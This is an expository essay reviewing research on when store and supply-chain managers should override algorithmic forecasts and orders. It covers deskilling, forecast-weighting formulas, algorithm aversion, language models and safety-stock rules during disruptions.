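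The study covers only two depots, and they were not randomly assigned to use the software. A well-run depot may be both more efficient and quicker to adopt new tools. Full use of the software also measures how closely planners followed it, not whether they were free to override it. The study is therefore weak evidence for enforcing the software's recommendations, but it is no evidence for giving planners the final say.

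The scores also depend on what the analyst counts, as the abstract of *Intelligent and efficient?* (2021), a related study of truck drivers, acknowledges. Suppose one depot delivers 100 pallets with ten driver-hours and another delivers 80 with the same hours. The second scores 80%, but it can score 100% if the analyst also counts deliveries made at the customer's preferred hour and the second depot is best at those. The route-planning study found that the sales managers' perspective mattered more for efficiency than the logistics managers', so the choice of objective is an open question there too. According to the University of Göttingen, the truck-driver study concluded that transport would need human experience and decision-making in the longer term. This forecast about the industry is little evidence of whether a driver's overrides save time.

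### Skills that people stop practising

The remaining argument concerns what happens when the software fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in process plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. She argued that operators who spend their time watching lose the ability to take over.

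An experienced operator changes a process in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around its target. Without practice, experienced operators gradually lose this skill. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Yet operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. She also knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present.

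A store manager has hours to react where a plant operator may have seconds, so a smooth response matters less. The loss of knowledge matters at least as much, because a manager's work in a disruption is almost entirely diagnosis and decisions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research on pilots which found that automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation, their diagnosis of failures and their decisions about what to do next.

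The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without software assistance, before and after four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible growths. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a different mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall.

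A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 would mean no change. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so the Norwegian data are hard to reconcile with a loss of that size, although the two studies counted different growths. The seven less experienced doctors did not get worse either, but three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Together, the two studies make a large and rapid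 loss of skill look doubtful among people who already have it, but they cannot rule out a slow loss.

The evidence is more worrying for people who have yet to learn the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that when Shen and Tamkin tested 52 programmers, those with AI assistance understood the code less well and were worse at reading and debugging it, especially if they had used the assistance passively. They were also not significantly faster. Bainbridge had a similar worry about later generations. A manager who ordered by hand for fifteen years may cope when the software fails, while a successor who has only ever approved its orders may not. None of these studies followed people who order stock or assign staff, so applying the findings to operations is an inference.

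Even if the loss is real, it argues for practice, and the right to override does not guarantee any. A manager who may override but always accepts gets no more practice than one who has to accept. Practice also has a price, because the manager does worse than the software while learning. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model this choice. In a simplified form, with skill and output on a scale from 0 to 1, practice pays when:

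chance of failure × skill gained > chance that the AI works × share of work done by hand × (AI's output − worker's output)

Suppose the AI fails 5% of the time, its output is 0.9, the worker's is 0.6, and the worker does a tenth of the work by hand. The expected loss of output from the manual work is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0285. To make up for it during failures, the worker would have to gain 0.57 in skill, which would exceed the top of the scale. If output during a failure is worth ten times as much as usual, a gain of 0.057 is enough. The argument from skill therefore depends heavily on how much is at stake when the software fails. In the full model, Singh and colleagues find that a firm whose workers cannot leave should involve its least skilled workers most, since they have the most to learn. If workers can move to other employers, the firm may do better to involve the most skilled, who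 value the chance to learn and might otherwise leave. These results are theoretical and have not been tested with data from firms.

A company can give managers practice more cheaply than by letting their orders go out. Singh and colleagues mention protocols that require workers to commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. A manager could write down an order, see the recommendation, and compare both with what sold, while the company carried out the recommendation. The manager would then get practice and feedback even if the company enforced every recommendation. A company might still leave the final decision to the manager because the manager has to answer for the result, but that reason is separate from the need for practice.

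Simulators are the other obvious answer. In *Surgery and technical skill decay*, 15 novices either trained on a keyhole surgery simulator or received no training. Five months later, the trained group had slipped slightly on the simulator but still performed well in an operation on a live pig. Such gains need upkeep, however. In *Low Frequency, High Complexity*, emergency doctors who had learned an ultrasound technique on a simulator lost over 30% of their proficiency in six months without retraining or clinical use. Novices in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* kept about three quarters of their improvement in speed and 60% of their improvement in rated quality after a year.

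Bainbridge recommended simulators where a short period of hands-on control in each shift was impractical. But she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A retailer could run an exercise in which managers reorder stock for last year's worst month with the software off and a major supplier missing, and repeat it every few months with a different supplier missing. This would give them practice in working out what a shortage affects and what to do first, which they could use even if the next disruption doesn't involve suppliers.

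## What managers know that the algorithm does not, and how well they use it

A manager can have important information that the algorithm lacks and still make the forecast worse. Suppose the algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units, but the manager has heard that a street festival will bring in extra customers. If the festival adds 20 units, the right forecast is 120. A manager who overestimates the effect and forecasts 160 is off by 40, twice the algorithm's error of 20.

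Researchers can test whether managers have information the algorithm lacks, separately from how well they use it. The study of college advisers, *Discretion in the Loop*, uses a test that Alur and colleagues devised for medical triage. The test compares cases that people treated differently even though the algorithm had the same data on them. In a retail version, an analyst would pair products with identical data and recommendations where the manager raised the order for only one of the two. If the manager is guessing, the product with the raised order will have the higher demand in about half the pairs. If that happens in 65 of 100 independent pairs, which is three standard errors above 50, the manager almost certainly had information the algorithm lacked.

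The advisers in the study held 5,269 meetings with students at Georgia State University. Five of the 20 kinds of intervention they could record passed the test, and the advisers plausibly used knowledge the algorithm lacked to target about two-thirds of their interventions. Their notes mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances. Passing the test does not prove expertise, because an adviser's help may change how a student does. Likewise, a larger order can increase sales by filling the shelf, so the retail version of the test needs figures for demand as well as sales. A manager who raises the right orders will also pass even if the increases are far too large.

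### How much weight a manager deserves

Suppose the algorithm and the manager each forecast demand, and neither is too high or too low on average. The company combines the two by giving the manager's forecast a weight w and the algorithm's forecast the rest:

combined forecast = w × manager's forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

A weight of 0 means full adherence, and a weight of 1 means ignoring the algorithm. Write σ_M and σ_A for the standard deviations of the manager's and the algorithm's errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of the combined error (its average squared size) is:

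V(w) = w²σ_M² + (1 − w)²σ_A²

As w rises, the manager's errors add to the variance at a rate of 2wσ_M², while the algorithm's errors contribute less, at a rate of 2(1 − w)σ_A². The variance is lowest where the two rates are equal, and solving for w gives the best weight:

w* = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_M²)

The best weight to put on the manager's forecast is therefore the algorithm's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. This weight can rise even when the manager's forecasts get worse, as long as the algorithm's error variance grows by a larger proportion than the manager's.

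Suppose that in normal times the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the manager's 20. The best weight on the manager's forecast is then 100/(100 + 400), or 0.20. If a shock raises the standard deviations to 40 and 30, the best weight rises to 1,600/(1,600 + 900), or 0.64, even though the manager's typical error has grown by half. The table shows the error variance of several ways of combining the forecasts.

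| Forecast | Normal times | After the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 100 | 1,600 |
| Manager alone | 400 | 900 |
| Halfway between them | 125 | 625 |
| Weight of 0.20 on the manager | 80 | 1,060 |
| Weight of 0.64 on the manager | 177 | 576 |

A manager who always averages their own forecast with the algorithm's raises the variance of the forecast error from 100 to 125 in normal times. After the shock, averaging reduces it from 1,600 to 625, close to the minimum possible, 576. A company that measured this manager only in quiet years would conclude, correctly for those years, that the overrides made its forecasts worse.

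The manager's forecast is useful even in normal times, when it is much less accurate than the algorithm's, because giving it the best weight, 0.20, reduces the variance to 80. Any positive weight less than twice the best one improves on the algorithm alone. The manager's weight therefore has to be below 0.40 in normal times, while after this shock any positive weight up to 1 helps. These numbers are invented. A shock that reduced the accuracy of the manager's forecast more than the algorithm's would lower the best weight.

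The formula changes if the two errors share a cause. Both forecasts may rely on last year's sales, or the manager may have looked at the algorithm's number before settling on one. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, the best weight becomes:

w* = (σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_M) / (σ_A² + σ_M² − 2ρσ_Aσ_M)

If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the manager's best weight in normal times is zero. A company that ignored the correlation and kept the weight at 0.20 would raise the variance from 100 to 112. After the shock, the same correlation raises the manager's best weight from 0.64 to 0.77, because correlation shifts the best weights towards the more accurate forecast, which is now the manager's. But combining the forecasts reduces the variance much less than it would if the errors were uncorrelated. The lowest possible variance is 831, compared with 900 for the manager's forecast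 alone.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a general model on the same idea, in which the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. People seem to overlook this. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and did not account for the correlation between the two, according to the abstract of their working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

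### People who hardly change the weight

Managers know more about some products than others, so they should give the algorithm's forecast more weight in some decisions than in others. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, expected people to ignore this and average their own forecast with the algorithm's at nearly the same weight every time, which they call naïve advice-weighting.

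Managers who average their own forecast with the algorithm's can adjust too much when they have no extra information and too little when they do. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 lunches on both Monday and Tuesday, and is right about ordinary demand. The manager, who is worse at predicting from past sales, would have forecast 90. On Monday the manager knows nothing else and forecasts the average, 95, when the correct forecast is 100. On Tuesday the manager also knows that a school group will buy 30 lunches, which raises the manager's own forecast to 120. The average is then 110, but the correct forecast is 130.

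Balakrishnan and colleagues had participants in an online experiment predict demand for 20 products with the algorithm's predictions available. Participants gave those predictions nearly constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked, reduced the error by 25%. This helps because managers can't tell which of their information the algorithm lacks unless they know what it already has. For example, a manager who raises the forecast for a bank holiday makes a mistake if the software has already done so.

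A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and toward adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for their private information. Their error fell by 34%. In the lunch example, the manager would leave Monday's 100 alone and add 30 on Tuesday. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports this approach with theory, and proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it lacks rather than asking for a complete forecast. People make random errors, and a complete forecast includes their errors about things the algorithm already handles well, such as the missing ten lunches.

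The remedy is harder to apply in a shop than in an experiment, where researchers can make sure that private information is true and relevant. A shop manager has to judge whether a rumour about a competitor is either. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes one encouraging case from a real workplace, though outside operations. Grimon and Mills studied child protection workers who decided which reported families to investigate. The workers knew that the algorithm had been trained only on family background, and that only they had the details of the call. Their decisions improved with the tool. However, their managers also trained them and encouraged them to consult the tool in team meetings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing what information the algorithm was based on.

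### Car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied the value of overriding stocking software at an American retailer of replacement car parts. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the software used local car registrations, the weather and each product's history to flag underperforming parts for removal from particular stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts.

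For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Because the choice was random, the comparison measures the effect of the overrides themselves.

Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it by more than 23% for growth-stage parts, which were new to the market. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or in decline, so it depends on the product mix. If, for example, new parts accounted for 5% of profits, overrides must have reduced profitability on the remaining parts by about 7.3%. With the same effects on each group, overrides would have broken even if new parts had accounted for about 24% of profits.

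Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers had private information about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to the dealer for replacements, and the dealer gets them from the original manufacturer. A supplier such as Bosch therefore knows which parts of a new model are selling long before an independent retailer has any sales history. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers talk about these sales very often.

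But the reported results do not rule out a simpler explanation. New parts sell poorly everywhere at first, so software that looks for weak sellers may flag them for removal too soon. Buyers who knew nothing about individual parts would also have beaten the software by keeping every new one. The company could test this by comparing the buyers' choices with a blanket rule against removing new parts. If the rule did as well, the buyers would have noticed a fault in the algorithm, which is useful, but they would not have shown special knowledge of individual parts.

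Although a product's old sales history no longer helps after a disruption, the product is comparable to a new one only if somebody else has already seen what is coming. A buyer of new car parts, for example, can ask a supplier who has watched dealers order them for two years. In the first week of a port closure, there may be nobody with that kind of knowledge to ask.

### Large cuts and small tweaks

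*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examines planners' adjustments to sales forecasts, using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. At three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

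*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same research, describes what happened inside the companies. Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91% of the forecasts their expensive software produced. A drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. A retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8% of their forecasts, but they had over 26,000 to make each week.

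At the three manufacturers, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if these companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

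The measure of error exaggerates that difference somewhat. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can miss by several hundred per cent, so a few wild overestimates can dominate the average. Some adjustments were very large. In Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, the manufacturers' upward adjustments averaged 57.5%, although the median was only 20.2%. But the measure does not explain all of the difference. At a company that Fildes and Goodwin consider typical, downward adjustments also did better on the median error, which extreme cases barely affect.

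Fildes and Goodwin explain the effect of size by saying that large changes take courage. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have reliable information about something important. Planners often make small changes to hedge when their information is poor, or to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and approve later ones unchanged as they get tired. If that is true, whether a product gets an override depends partly on its place on the agenda.

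This explanation also means that the size of an adjustment is only a sign of good information. Telling planners to make bolder changes would not improve their forecasts, because they would start making large changes for poor reasons. The bias towards upward adjustments is easier to correct. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. If a planner's forecasts for promotions are 20 units too high on average, the company can subtract 20 before deciding how much weight to give them. The 2009 study includes statistical models for removing such biases.

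The retailer's forecasters often estimated the level that demand would rarely exceed, so that the shops would not run out. The researchers scored them as if they were predicting the most likely level, and by that measure upward adjustments more than doubled the error, from 32% to 65%. But nobody had worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, and anyone who took the adjusted figure for a plain forecast and added safety stock would allow for the same risk twice.

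The retailer also supplied about 84% of the 66,068 forecasts listed in the 2006 paper, so the finding that adjustments help is based on the manufacturers' 10,328 forecasts, which is still a large sample.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million AI-generated forecasts at a large European retailer, one for each product, store and day in 2019. Upward and downward adjustments differed here too, with large increases common and often inaccurate, and large cuts rarer and generally more accurate. Overall, the planners did not improve accuracy. One possible reason is that the software was better. The manufacturers in the earlier research used simple methods that project past sales forward, so a planner who knew about next month's promotion had an advantage. A system that already allows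 for discounts and holidays leaves less for the planner to add. The two sets of companies also differ in other ways, so this is a guess.

A manager may not be able to improve a difficult forecast. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found in a retail field experiment that human intervention helped most when the forecast looked far ahead and uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help over short horizons with high uncertainty. This makes sense if most short-term swings are noise that nobody can predict, while a planner may know about next year's product range months in advance. After a shock, managers must make urgent decisions under high uncertainty, where intervention is least likely to help, so they need specific information about the shock to improve the forecast.

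### The judges who beat the algorithm

All these averages combine good and bad decision-makers, and evidence from outside operations suggests that they can differ widely. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. A court learns whether a defendant would misbehave on bail only if the judge grants it, much as a shop that sells out never learns how much more it could have sold. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes.

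One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests they did better because they were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

There is no reason to expect the same 10% among store managers, who decide on quantities and usually find out within days how much they sold. But the result shows that some people's overrides can help even when overrides do harm on average. Suppose that ten managers each make 100 overrides a year. Nine of them lose 5 per override, and the tenth gains 20. Forbidding all overrides would save the company 2,500 a year. Forbidding only the nine from overriding would save 4,500, because the company would keep the 2,000 that the tenth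 gains. But it would first have to identify the tenth manager, and one manager out of ten may look good by luck.

### Overrides that carry no information

Some overrides reflect how people feel about the algorithm, or about being seen to follow it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper, which found that people avoid even a superior algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. This is worrying for a company whose managers see the software's errors every day.

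*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement. It also describes experiments with logic problems from the 1990s, in which Dijkstra and colleagues found that participants agreed more with an argument when it was attributed to a computer program instead of a human being. The preference survived even after participants saw the system make mistakes. However, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that a stated preference for one kind of adviser did not predict whether or how people used its advice. A company therefore learns little about how often managers will override the software by asking whether they trust it.

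People may still give an algorithm less credit for success. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of right and wrong predictions and told them the predictions came from an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. If managers react the same way, a year of good recommendations will earn the software less trust than it would earn a colleague.

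Overconfidence can also look like distrust of the algorithm. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people checking facts gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they underestimated the AI. Suppose the normal-times manager, whose errors have a standard deviation of 20, believes it is 8. The formula then gives the manager's own forecast a weight of 100/(100 + 64), or 0.61. A manager who judges their own errors correctly but believes the algorithm's standard deviation is 25 instead of 10 arrives at 625/(625 + 400), which is also 0.61. Both managers make the same override, which raises the error variance from the algorithm's 100 to 164. To correct the mistake, however, the first manager needs to see their own record, while the second needs to see the algorithm's.

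Discretion can also let managers act on habit. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices because it expected them to know their own markets. The managers did not use this freedom for the first two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Local knowledge should lead to different changes in different places, so this shared tendency looks more like a bias, although some of the increases may have been justified.

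Almog's 2025 experiment tested whether people ignore good advice because they care how taking it makes them look. He recruited 220 Americans online to classify 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and clocks. After each answer, participants saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. They received $7 for taking part and another $5 if their final answer was correct in one randomly selected round, so they had no financial reason to reject good advice.

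All participants knew they would learn in a short video call at the end whether they had won the bonus. Half also knew that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer, compared with the average. This group switched 4.5 percentage points less often, a relative drop of about a tenth, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They were also 55% more likely to report feeling uncomfortable about the call.

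The effect is small, but participants were under little pressure, since they spent only a minute or two with a stranger who had no power over their pay. Almog expects stronger effects at work, where people care about their colleagues' opinions and the task reflects on their intelligence. That is plausible, but the same concern could also lead managers to follow the algorithm. Almog cites research suggesting that an algorithm's recommendation can protect a judge's reputation when a decision turns out badly. Amazon planned to monitor every deviation from its staffing software. Managers who know that head office counts their deviations might accept recommendations they know to be wrong. A company could then achieve nearly perfect adherence but lose the managers' private information that it had hoped to keep.

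### Language models that read the news

A manager knows more than the algorithm only until someone gives the algorithm the same information. Traditional forecasting software works from numbers, so a news report or an email does not affect its forecast until somebody turns it into a number. A language model can read both. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* lists events that managers may know more about than the system: a supplier strike, a weather event, a competitor's supply problems. All three are often in the news. The model could also read a customer's email about doubling next month's order, if the company gives it access to its messages.

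Some knowledge is never written down. The car-parts buyers learned about new products by talking with suppliers, and the Central European bakery workers who overruled their software relied partly on their senses. Language models should therefore narrow the manager's advantage more where it comes from reading than where it comes from talking to people or being on site.

There is little evidence on how far language models have replaced managers' knowledge in operations. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model assistants improved people's forecasts. It compared an assistant designed to give high-quality advice with one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). The study tested general forecasting rather than stock orders, and better forecasts by people using a model do not show that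 the model could replace what they know. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, the 2026 ordering experiment, a language model sometimes overlooked lost orders, and people on the whole improved on its recommendations. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

A model that processes a news report of a port closure still has to determine which products come through the port, how long the stock will last and what customers will buy instead. The company's databases may contain the data for the first two. Predicting what customers will buy requires judgement about something that has rarely happened before, and the manager may have no better basis for it than the model.

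A company could measure the manager's remaining advantage by giving a language model the company's messages and the news, then repeating the matched-pair test with products that the improved system cannot distinguish. If the product whose order the manager raised had the higher demand in 65 of 100 pairs before the change but only 52 afterwards, most of what the manager knew would have been in the text.

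The manager may well be using a language model too. If the manager bases a view on a summary from the same model that feeds the forecast, both the view and the forecast will miss whatever the summary left out, and their errors will become correlated. With the normal-times figures used earlier, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to reduce the best weight on the manager's view to zero. The manager can avoid some of this correlation by writing down a view before reading the summary, and by using the time saved to ask suppliers and staff for information the model cannot access.

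## Whether managers or algorithms adjust better after a disruption

A disruption usually makes both the algorithm and the manager less accurate, so the case for overriding depends on whose errors grow more. Toilet paper shows how an algorithm goes wrong. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, it is the usual example of a perfectly forecastable product, because people use about the same amount all year. But when lockdowns began in 2020, some customers bought months' worth of staples in a single day.

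Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs a day, and its software forecasts daily sales as the average of the past 28 days. Panic buying triples sales for a week, after which they fall to 60 a day because customers have stocked up. On the first day of the panic, the forecast is still 100, but the shop could sell 300. By the end of that week the forecast has risen to 150, just as sales drop to 60. Three weeks later it is still 120, twice what the shop is selling. The software therefore orders too little during the panic and too much after it. A manager who realises that customers are hoarding can expect sales to fall afterwards, although nobody can be sure when.

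### Reacting too much and too little

People also find it hard to judge how far to revise a forecast. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had participants watch a series of signals and judge whether the process behind them had changed. Participants paid too much attention to the signals and too little to how reliable the signals were and how often the process changed. They underreacted in unstable settings with clear signals and overreacted in stable settings with noisy ones. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found a similar pattern when participants forecast demand from past data. These mistakes reduced accuracy more in stable settings than in unstable ones.

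The right reaction depends on how much of a surprise is lasting change and how much is noise. Suppose the underlying level of demand drifts randomly from day to day, and each day's sales also include noise that means nothing for tomorrow. Write r for the standard deviation of the daily drift divided by that of the noise. The best forecaster then revises each forecast by this share of the latest error:

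α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/r²))

If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the drift 1, the best share of the error to correct is about 0.10, so the forecast should move by 5 units after an error of 50. If a disruption raises the drift to 10, the best share is 0.62 and the forecast should move by 31 units after the same error. The table shows the standard deviation of the forecast error for software tuned to the stable period, software tuned to the unstable period, and a person who corrects 0.40 of the error in both.

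| Share of each error used to revise the forecast | Stable demand | Unstable demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (software tuned to stable demand) | 10.5 | 25.1 |
| 0.40 (a person who never changes the share) | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| 0.62 (software tuned to unstable demand) | 12.1 | 16.2 |

The person overreacts while demand is stable and underreacts once it becomes unstable, as participants did in the experiments. But the software tuned to stable demand underreacts far more after the change, because nobody has updated its setting. The person therefore does slightly worse than that software before the disruption and much better after it. This does not show that people adapt better than algorithms in general, since software that changed its own setting would do better than both.

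The person in the table is also unrealistically consistent. Real managers revise by different amounts on different days for no good reason. If this inconsistency added an independent error with a standard deviation of about 19 to each forecast, it would eliminate the person's advantage over the outdated software.

### Why uncertainty makes people reject algorithms

When demand becomes hard to predict, managers may rely less on their software even if it has adapted well. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*) found that people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were less predictable. They attribute this to diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, people see more difference between a perfect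 forecast and one that misses by 2 than between misses of 10 and 12 (Chicago Booth, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*).

Someone can prefer the less accurate forecaster if each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. The person's average error is 5, so the algorithm is more accurate. But if discomfort equals the square root of the error, the algorithm causes a discomfort of 2 and the person causes about 1.6 on average.

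Greater uncertainty strengthens this preference because the algorithm is then rarely exactly right. If its errors follow a bell curve, raising the standard deviation from 2 to 10 reduces its chance of coming within one unit of the answer from 38% to 8%. Any other forecaster faces the same difficulty, but participants thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. They chose those predictions more often as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

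This preference costs a retailer money. In the earlier ordering example, each unit short costs the retailer 4, so its loss keeps growing with the shortage while the manager's discomfort levels off.

Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments do not show that managers are wrong to rely less on an algorithm after a disruption, because the algorithm they used always followed the best possible strategy. An ordering program fitted to last year's sales may fall far short of that. But people would probably override more after a shock even if the software had adjusted perfectly, so a jump in overrides is poor evidence that the software has failed.

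### An online grocer's safety stock

Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, studied what managers did at one distribution centre of a large European online grocer before and during COVID-19. The grocer's software calculated each order like this:

order = forecast demand until the delivery arrives + safety stock − stock on hand or already ordered

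Managers could change these inputs. Safety stock was the easiest to change, because the forecasts came from a separate system that was hard to adjust and the company's auditors relied on the stock records. The software set safety stock as a multiple of the standard deviation of past forecast errors. If errors follow a bell curve and the company wants enough stock 95% of the time, the multiple is 1.645.

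The difficulty in a disruption is estimating how large the forecast errors are going to be. Wang and colleagues simulated three rules that used the same demand forecasts and differed only in this estimate. The 30-day rule, which they believe the grocer was already using, takes the variance of the forecast errors over the past 30 days and gives each day equal weight. Exponential smoothing gives recent errors more weight. Each day it updates the estimated variance as follows, where β is between 0 and 1:

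new variance = (1 − β) × old variance + β × latest error²

Financial analysts use the third rule, GARCH, for markets with calm and turbulent spells. It also combines the old variance with the latest squared error, but adds a constant that pulls the estimate back towards its long-run level.

Suppose forecast errors are normally about 10 units, rise to 30 for a month and then return to 10. The table shows the safety stock each rule would set, with exponential smoothing at β = 0.5.

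| Time | 30-day rule | Exponential smoothing | Right amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 days into it | 25 | 49 | 49 |
| 15 days into it | 37 | 49 | 49 |
| 30 days into it | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 5 days after it ends | 46 | 18 | 16 |

The 30-day rule takes a month to catch up and then keeps too much stock for most of another month. A β of 0.5 also has a drawback, because one day when the forecast happens to be exactly right halves the estimated variance. Wang and colleagues had their program recalculate β every day, but they report that a constant 0.5 worked about as well.

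They then compared the three rules with the managers' actual orders. The data from before the disruption covered 17 kinds of fresh fruit and vegetables from October 2018 to September 2019. The data from the disruption covered 28 products, including meat, drinks and toiletries, for all of 2020. Availability was the share of days on which a product did not run out.

Before the disruption, availability did not differ significantly in a test across the actual orders and all three rules. In a direct comparison, however, availability was 3.3 percentage points higher under the 30-day rule than under the actual orders (p = 0.02), so the managers may already have been lowering it somewhat. Exponential smoothing cut average stock by 39.2% with no significant change in availability.

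In 2020, following the 30-day rule would have raised availability by 8.9 percentage points (a relative increase of 10.6%), and either of the faster rules would have raised it by 13.6 points (16.2%). These figures imply that the average product was out of stock on about 16 of every 100 days under the managers' orders, and would have been out of stock on about 7 under the 30-day rule and 2 or 3 under the faster rules.

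The managers were right that the 30-day rule was too slow, and during the pandemic they tended to order more than it recommended. But their larger orders were associated with more shortages. The 30-day rule would have held less stock than they did, by about 2.3 days of sales (p = 0.02), although the overall test found no significant difference in stock between the methods. A warehouse can have too much stock and too many shortages at once, for example by holding three weeks' worth of shampoo and no flour.

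These figures probably exaggerate the algorithms' advantage, because Wang and colleagues had to use recorded sales in place of demand. Suppose customers wanted 100 bags of flour on a day when the warehouse had 60. Recorded sales would be 60, so a simulated rule that stocked 70 would appear to meet demand with ten bags to spare, when it would really have fallen 30 short. Whenever the real warehouse ran out, the simulated rule needed only slightly more stock to count as a success. The warehouse ran out on more days in 2020, so the bias was probably larger that year.

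The simulation also simplifies how suppliers behave. If a supplier delivered half of an order of 200, the simulation has it deliver half of an order of 120. In reality, the supplier might have sent all 120, or the same 100 as before. Wang and colleagues kept delivery times fixed, and report that these times did not change at the company during the pandemic. Their order formula ignores batch sizes, although some suppliers accepted orders only in fixed multiples.

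It is also uncertain how much of the difference between the two periods was due to the disruption, because the researchers compared different products, and managers may be worse at ordering toiletries than lettuce. The researchers also inferred the existing rule from an interview and from how well it matched past orders. The match was much worse in 2020, which they plausibly attributed to managers' overrides, but a different rule in the software would also produce a poor match.

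Still, the study is one of the few that test managers' adjustments against real data from a crisis, and each simulated rule used only information available at the time. Its most convincing result is that the faster rules raised availability by 4.7 percentage points more than the 30-day rule did, because both figures come from the same simulation.

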